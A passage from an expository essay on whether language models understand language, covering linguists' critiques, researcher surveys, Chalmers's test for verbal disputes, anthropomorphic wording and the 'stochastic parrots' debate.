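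Gary Lupyan, a psychologist who worked on the reply to Dentella, applies a simpler standard, whether the system can use language. He complains that some critics ask models to draw the tree diagrams linguists use for sentence structure, which his five-year-old can't draw either, despite speaking perfectly well. By his standard, current models are very close to human language, and if a theory of grammar doesn't fit them, the theory may be wrong. In an informal experiment, Lupyan asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible. GPT-5 did as well as the people, with sentences such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", and the participants couldn't reliably tell which sentences it had written.

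Bolhuis and colleagues argue that none of this is about language. In their view, human language is a system inside the mind that builds structured thoughts, and speech and writing are only its outward expression. A language model estimates the probabilities of strings of words, as the mathematician Andrey Markov did in 1913 with the vowels and consonants in a poem by Pushkin. They write that it may "quack like a duck" but isn't one. They would consider a model close to human language if it had the same internal system, developed it in the same way from very little input, and rejected the same impossible languages.

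Futrell and Mahowald call one step in this argument a straw man. A system trained on strings may still represent more than strings, just as children learn from streams of sound and end up with more than patterns of sound. A system that produces probabilities can also use structure, and linguists have had grammars that do both for decades. This seems right, so Bolhuis and colleagues can't settle the matter by pointing out what kind of system a language model is. They need evidence about what is inside it, and their stronger evidence is about learning.

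Other critics accept that language models have learned something real but doubt that the models explain human language. According to the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), the linguist Philip Resnik argues that language models are good tools, but that calling them models of the mind overstates the case and feeds hype. Jeff Lidz and Katherine Howitt say that language models explain how children acquire language less well than linguistic theory does. For these critics, a model that produces good sentences still isn't close to human language unless it also works or develops as human language does.

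Futrell and Mahowald reply to Resnik with his own example of sharks, which find prey by detecting electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. They say dolphin scientists, if there were any, would learn a lot from studying sharks. This is a good reason to study language models to learn about human language, but Futrell and Mahowald concede a good deal to Resnik by giving it, because it would apply equally if models processed language in a completely different way from people.

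Better experiments could narrow some of these disagreements. Suppose someone trained a model on 9 million words of ordinary talk, and it ended up speaking like a five-year-old after making children's mistakes in roughly the order that children make them. Lidz and Howitt would have to take it seriously as an account of how children learn. Lupyan's view would hardly change, since he already thinks that models have learned to use language. The result would also remove most of the evidence that Bolhuis and colleagues offer. They could still say that a probabilistic system can never be real language, but they would be relying on their definition of language rather than on anything that models fail to do.

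## How much of the dispute is about the word, and what the word does

If no result about language models could change someone's view on whether they understand language, that view probably rests on a definition of "understanding". People can disagree about the word and the facts at the same time, so this doesn't make the dispute over machine understanding empty. But a reader has to separate the two disagreements before deciding who is right.

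### What researchers say

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers on the field's most controversial questions (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Three items concerned understanding. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, given "enough data and computational resources", "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". For a model that also learns from images, sensor data and the like, 67% agreed. Only 36% agreed that researchers "can, in principle, evaluate the degree to which a model understands natural language" from its scores on text-only tests.

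The 51% agreed that some possible model could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", which is a much weaker claim than that existing language models understood it. The survey labels the item "LMs understand language", but respondents saw only the full statement. The people who disagreed were making the bolder claim, that no amount of text could give any model any non-trivial understanding.

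Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because any definition would have begged the question or annoyed part of the field. They told respondents to use the word as they thought the community should use it, so two people who ticked "agree" may have meant quite different things. Many respondents complained that the lack of a definition made the items harder to answer, though only 3% to 5% marked any of them as ill-posed.

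The answers contain a clue about what people meant by "understanding". Since 51% thought that a text-only model could understand and 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, at least about 15% must have accepted the first claim and not the second. For them, understanding must involve more than doing well in text. They wanted either performance outside text, such as following instructions in a kitchen, or something besides performance.

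The sample was small and lopsided. The published results cover 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey. These 327 had each written at least two papers for the field's main conferences in the previous three years, and they were about 5% of all the researchers who met that criterion. On the text-only item, 58% of men and 37% of women agreed, as did 61% of respondents in the United States and 31% of those in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. If they had also made up 35% of the sample, and agreement rates inside and outside the United States had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been in the mid-40s. Everyone judged the same hypothetical model, so the gaps between groups can't come from having tried different products. They may come from different views of what can be learned from text or from different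 uses of the word "understand", but the answers aren't enough to tell which.

A later survey by Højer and colleagues asked about intelligence instead. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they collected complete responses from 303 researchers, mostly academics, in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, though more thought that future systems built on similar technology might be.

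This result is less clearly a dispute about a word, because Højer and colleagues also asked what intelligence requires, and researchers in different fields and at different career stages mostly gave the same answers. Generalization was chosen by 86%, and adaptability and reasoning by 83% each. For each of the three, 54% to 59% thought the systems of the time lacked it. Many of the sceptics therefore seem to have had a factual objection, which later systems could meet. The answers predate the models and mathematical proofs of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

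Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it. Many stopped after the background questions, just before they would have had to say what they meant by "intelligence". People abandon online surveys for many reasons, but Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find the word hard to define.

### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about a word. It starts with a case from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always facing him with the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if the phrase means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who argue about this agree on where the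 man and the squirrel were at every moment.

For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the expression, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, it was almost certainly verbal.

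The new sentence counts as part of the original dispute if settling it either way would settle the original. For example, astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet can describe its size, its orbit and what else is nearby without using the word "planet", and it is hard to find anything left for them to disagree about.

Suppose two linguists disagree about whether Claude Fable 5.2 understands English. Ana says it does and Tom says it doesn't. A referee bans the words "understand", "comprehend" and "grasp", and asks the linguists other questions.

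- Would the model notice that clause 9 of a new rental contract contradicts clause 4? Both expect that it usually would.
- Would it pick out the most important finding in a long research report? Both have seen Epoch AI's results and expect that it often wouldn't.
- When it answers a question about the contract, does the answer depend on an internal record of who owes what to whom? Ana thinks so. Tom thinks that the model only matches phrases from similar contracts.
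- Does it have any conscious experience? Neither of them thinks so.

Ana and Tom disagree about a fact: whether the model has an internal record. Researchers could look for the record with a probe, then alter it to see whether the model's answers change, as they did with the Othello network. If finding the record would change Tom's mind about the model, and not finding it would change Ana's, then their dispute is about the facts.

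But perhaps Tom would say that the record makes no difference, because nothing without experience understands anything. Then his disagreement with Ana about the record isn't part of their dispute over whether the model understands. They agree that the model has no experience, so the dispute is only about whether the word "understand" requires it.

People who argue about machine understanding often cite evidence that wouldn't have changed their answer if it had come out the other way. The test's main practical use is to exclude much of this evidence by asking, "If you turned out to be wrong about this, would you change your mind?"

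Chalmers stresses that two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while another two have a factual dispute over the same sentence. So whether the debate over machine understanding is merely verbal depends on who is disagreeing. Bender and Koller's dispute with Julian Michael, who also led the 2022 survey, is partly factual. One can ask, without using the word "meaning", how many words the octopus would have to learn ashore before it could work out the rest from the messages.

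The test has an exception. If a language had only one moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement, although the disagreement would be real. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for words that express very basic concepts. "Understand" is probably not one of those words, since Ana and Tom could say so much without it. "Experience" may well be. If Tom thought the model felt something when it processed a sad letter, and the referee banned "feel", "experience" and "conscious", he and Ana would still disagree, but he might be unable to say what about.

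Splitting the word is sometimes easier than banning it. Let "understand₁" mean using English appropriately in new situations, and let "understand₂" mean doing so while having the relevant experiences. Ana and Tom may find they agree that the model understands₁ but doesn't understand₂. They can then discuss the better question of whether someone who comforts the bereaved needs to understand₂.

### One claim, five steps

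Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has examined its internal representations, Dr A its test scores, Dr E its history and Dr P whether it experiences anything. Unless they state what they think understanding is, they will talk past one another. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues propose a five-step procedure.

Take an invented claim: that a therapy chatbot understands what patients mean by "anxious". Suppose that everyone accepts four facts.

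- In new messages, the chatbot distinguishes "anxious about the scan" from "anxious to get home" as reliably as therapists do.
- It has an internal state that separates dread from eagerness, and when researchers alter this state, the replies change to match.
- Its developers trained it for the job on conversations that another language model had made up.
- Nobody has any reason to think that it has ever felt anxious.

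The first step is to specify the system, which here is the chatbot that patients use, with its developers' instructions and any records it can search. Results for the underlying model alone wouldn't be enough. The second step is to specify the target, which is what patients mean by a word. This is much narrower than anxiety itself, which also has causes, treatments and a characteristic feeling.

The third step is to choose an account of understanding and any extra requirements. The fourth is to check that the evidence suits the account and is broad enough for the claim. Since the tests used written messages, the claim should cover only written messages, not a patient crying on the phone. The fifth is to reach a verdict, which depends on the choices made in the third step.

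| Account | Verdict on the same four facts |
|---|---|
| Ability-based | Yes, because it interprets new messages as well as therapists do |
| Model-based | Yes for dread and eagerness, which it represents and uses |
| Either, plus a causal-history requirement | Doubtful, because its link to anxious people runs through another model's inventions |
| Either, plus an experience requirement | No |

The doubtful verdict could go either way. Chen and colleagues say that machine-made training data weakens a system's link to the real world, but the model that generated the conversations was trained on human writing, so the system is still indirectly linked to anxious people.

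Which row matters depends on what people want the chatbot for. Chen and colleagues suggest that ability matters most for tools, internal models for systems that scientists want to learn from, and history and experience for social partners such as therapists and companions. A clinic that wants to sort messages by urgency needs only what the first row describes. A patient who wants to talk to someone who knows what a panic attack is like cares about the last. If a company advertises that its chatbot "understands what you're going through", the patient may well take this as a claim about the last row, while the company has evidence only for the first.

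Chen and colleagues also think that people who agree on the facts could disagree about letting an AI psychiatrist prescribe drugs, because they attribute different kinds of understanding to it. Such disagreements may arise that way, but arguing about understanding isn't a good way to settle them. Without the word, the two sides could still ask how often the system prescribes the wrong drug, whether it notices when a patient is getting worse, and who is liable if it doesn't. A regulator who had those answers would seem to gain nothing from also deciding whether the system "understands".

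### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to define "understand" whenever one uses it, and the five steps are a thorough version of this. Defining the word works well in a research paper, where the definition can sit next to the evidence, but badly in a headline, because readers take "understands" in its everyday sense however the paper defines it. Some definitions are also likely to be wrong. Chalmers points out that people can use a word competently without being able to define it, so a researcher who has to define "understand" may choose something that is easy to measure but that hardly anybody means by the word.

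Another remedy is to accept that there are several kinds of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that AI research had created new "modes of understanding" within a larger "zoo of related concepts", and compared these modes to species adapted to different environments. They expected statistical models to do best where there is an enormous record to learn from and performance matters most, and human understanding to do best where knowledge is scarce and causes are clear. Melanie Mitchell still held a similar view in her 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, where she called AI a form of "alien intelligence" and proposed studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, who can't explain themselves either.

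This makes it possible to give a system credit without implying that it is like a person. But without some limit on what counts as a kind of understanding, LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, could be said to have "tabular understanding", and every program that gives right answers would understand something in its own way. A new kind of understanding needs to share something with the familiar kind, such as coping with new cases, or calling it "understanding" adds no information. The proposed division of labour also now looks less plausible, because a proof of a famous open problem isn't what one would expect from a system whose strength is the historical record.

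The last remedy is to avoid applying the word "understanding" to machines. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan urged caution with words such as "knows" and "believes". When someone asks a language model who first walked on the Moon, he wrote, they are really asking which words are likely to follow that text, given how words are distributed in human writing. This is a useful reminder about a model fresh from pretraining, but it is less accurate for a current chat model, which has had further training.

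Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, go much further. They say AI doesn't make "mistakes" or actually answer questions, and that such words hide the limits of what they call probabilistic automation. In a follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they recommend describing systems by what people build or use them to do, presenting people as the ones who act, and dropping flattering comparisons with thought. They admit the results can be clunky. Under this advice, "The chatbot understands tenancy law" might become "Tenants use the chatbot to produce text that usually agrees with what a lawyer would tell them."

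That sentence is longer than the original but better, because it states something one could check. The habit extends McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics from the names of procedures to ordinary sentences. It causes trouble when the question is about what happens inside the system. "The network uses a record of the board to choose its moves" also describes a machine in terms that people apply to players, and the interventions on the Othello network showed that something like it is true. A rule against all such language would make that discovery hard to report. And "It does not actually answer your questions" is a contested claim about what these systems lack, so it is no more neutral than the wording it replaces.

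Chalmers bans a word temporarily to find out what people disagree about. Bender and Inie would ban it permanently, which settles a disagreement in their favour before anyone has stated it. For most purposes, a mixture of the two approaches seems best. Researchers who study understanding should define it, and everyone else can usually name the task instead, because "answers questions about contracts" is more informative than "understands contracts" and harder to misread.

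### Effects on readers

Some verbal disputes still matter. Chalmers gives the examples of "torture" and "terrorism". People might agree on exactly what happened but care a great deal about the label because of the attitudes that come with it. "Understand" has similar but milder associations. We rely on people who understand us, and we hold them responsible if they ignore what they understood.

Human-like language about computers is becoming more common. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) measures it by removing the system's name from a sentence and using a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. "He" or "she" is fairly likely in "___ understood my question", while "it" is far more likely in "We ran ___ on eight chips". The score is the logarithm of the probability of a human pronoun divided by the probability of "it", so it is zero when the two are equally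 likely and rises as the wording gets more human. Scores rose steadily across fifteen years of research papers and were highest in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on.

Lin describes a similar pattern in other work, including a shift in news coverage towards presenting AI as both dangerous and human-like after ChatGPT's release. These measurements show how people write, but not that they exaggerate. Part of the rise may be due to changes in the systems themselves. In 2010, few programs did anything a reporter would be tempted to describe as answering a question.

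There is much less evidence that wording changes what readers believe. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that human-like framing and design can make users rely on AI too much, but experiments suggest that design matters more than framing.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, written in either human-like or plainer terms, and asked about trust. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. The type of product seemed to matter more, and the effect of the wording varied with it. The result is more convincing because one of the researchers, Bender, is among the strongest critics of such wording.

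In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated chatbot that replied in text, with or without a voice, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People rated the information as more accurate when there was a voice. They also rated it as more accurate and less risky when the chatbot said "I", but only in one of the contexts tested.

Lin also mentions nationally representative studies in which the metaphors people choose for AI are linked to how much they trust it and whether they use it. The link could run in either direction, because someone who already trusts a chatbot is more likely to call it a friend. So nobody has shown that writing "understands" in an article makes readers trust a system much more. The word may matter less than one would think, because a fluent conversation makes people feel understood whether or not anybody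 has told them the program understands (the ELIZA effect).

Wording may have more influence on who gets blamed. Brookings says that in policy, human-like terms can draw attention away from the companies and institutions that build and use a system. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be separately responsible. People would be unlikely to suggest that a misprinted timetable was responsible for its own errors.

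### Overclaiming and underclaiming

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accuse the AI industry of systematically describing systems as more capable than the evidence shows. They think the hype helps companies attract money and replace workers with something worse. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself, because people use it as if it named a coherent set of technologies, which she says it doesn't.

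She has a good point about the term. It covers chess programs, spam filters and chat models, so a success with one can make the others look clever. Her wider criticism also fits much of the history, from the New York Times's "no foreseeable limits" in 1954 to the 2018 headlines saying machines read better than people.

Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the 2022 survey, warned against the opposite mistake in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He argued that NLP researchers, often in reaction to hype, had made many false or misleading claims about what the best systems couldn't do. For example, the distracting sentence about Jeff Dean fooled question-answering systems in 2017, and researchers kept citing the result as if it described current systems even after much better ones had appeared. Bowman thought such claims damaged researchers' credibility when they warned about present harms, such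 as biased screening of job applicants, and left people less prepared for far more capable systems.

Mitchell and Krakauer quote examples from both sides. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, wrote that systems like the company's chatbot LaMDA "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". His evidence was largely what LaMDA said in conversation, the sort of evidence that ELIZA made suspect. In 2022 Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it trained until the end of the universe. Because their claim covered every possible model of this kind and any amount of training, the failures of 2022 models could not support it. Browning and LeCun needed an argument about what text leaves out, and the evidence on whether it leaves out too much is mixed.

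Underclaiming also appears in rules. Lin found that in April 2026 two publishers of psychology journals were telling authors that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The publishers reasonably wanted authors to check their work and take responsibility for it, but that rule would be just as reasonable if the models could think critically, since an author is responsible for a human assistant's errors too. The statement about thinking is unnecessary and could make the policy outdated, and six months later an AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

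Overclaiming has a more obvious motive than underclaiming, because companies earn money from it. That justifies checking companies' claims with particular care, but not leaning towards the lower estimate. Bowman's warning was timely, because models improved so quickly after 2022 that a true statement about what they couldn't do might be false within a year. Reports of failures should therefore name the system and the date.

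The same person can also both overestimate and underestimate the same model. Epoch AI found that leading models had trouble identifying the key findings in research, although such models can answer specialist questions that most people can't answer. Saying that such a model "understands science" overstates its ability to identify key findings, while saying that it "doesn't understand science" understates its ability to answer specialist questions. A claim somewhere between the two would also be inaccurate, because the model is much better at some scientific tasks than others.

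### "Stochastic parrots"

The best-known phrase in this debate is "stochastic parrots", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (an AI ethics researcher, not the Melanie Mitchell of the "zoo"). "Stochastic" means random in a way that follows probabilities. The paper uses the phrase for a language model that stitches together bits of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

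Most of the 2021 paper was about risks that do not depend on whether a model understands anything. Bender's 2025 lecture slides list them: the environmental impact of ever larger models, the money needed to take part in research, undocumented training data full of dominant and sometimes hateful viewpoints, and generated text that can mislead people or reinforce oppression. A model that understood language would still use electricity, and it could mislead people more effectively. As Lin says, the phrase was shorthand for this broad critique, and it became a general theory of what language models are only when people detached it from the paper.

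The term "stochastic parrot" now stands for several different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates at least seven. One, which the post says was never true, is that language models are Markov chains over tokens, roughly like older programs that counted words. Another is that their apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching, which looked plausible for BERT but looks much weaker today. A third is that they have the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning. The post calls some of the remaining versions "unkillable" because no evidence could refute them.

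This is what we would expect from Chalmers's test. Two people can argue about whether a chat model is a stochastic parrot while one is thinking of Markov chains and the other of consciousness. If they stop using the phrase, they may find that they agree about both.

Margaret Mitchell herself tried to limit the use of "stochastic parrot" in a 2026 blog post, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she distinguishes language models from AI systems and says the phrase was never about AI systems. She also defends it as a guard against "anthropomorphic traps", where people start to treat software as human. The LessWrong post says people do fall into such traps, but that the phrase didn't originally make this point. However, the 2021 paper did warn, in the paragraph after the phrase, about the risks of text that only seems fluent and coherent.

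Her distinction is sensible. It gives the phrase roughly the same limited scope as Bender and Koller's thesis, so when critics call a current assistant a stochastic parrot, as they often do, they go beyond what at least one of the phrase's inventors thinks it means. Bender uses it more widely. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that it was a way "to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". The phrase does that very well, but it states the conclusion without giving the argument a doubter would want.
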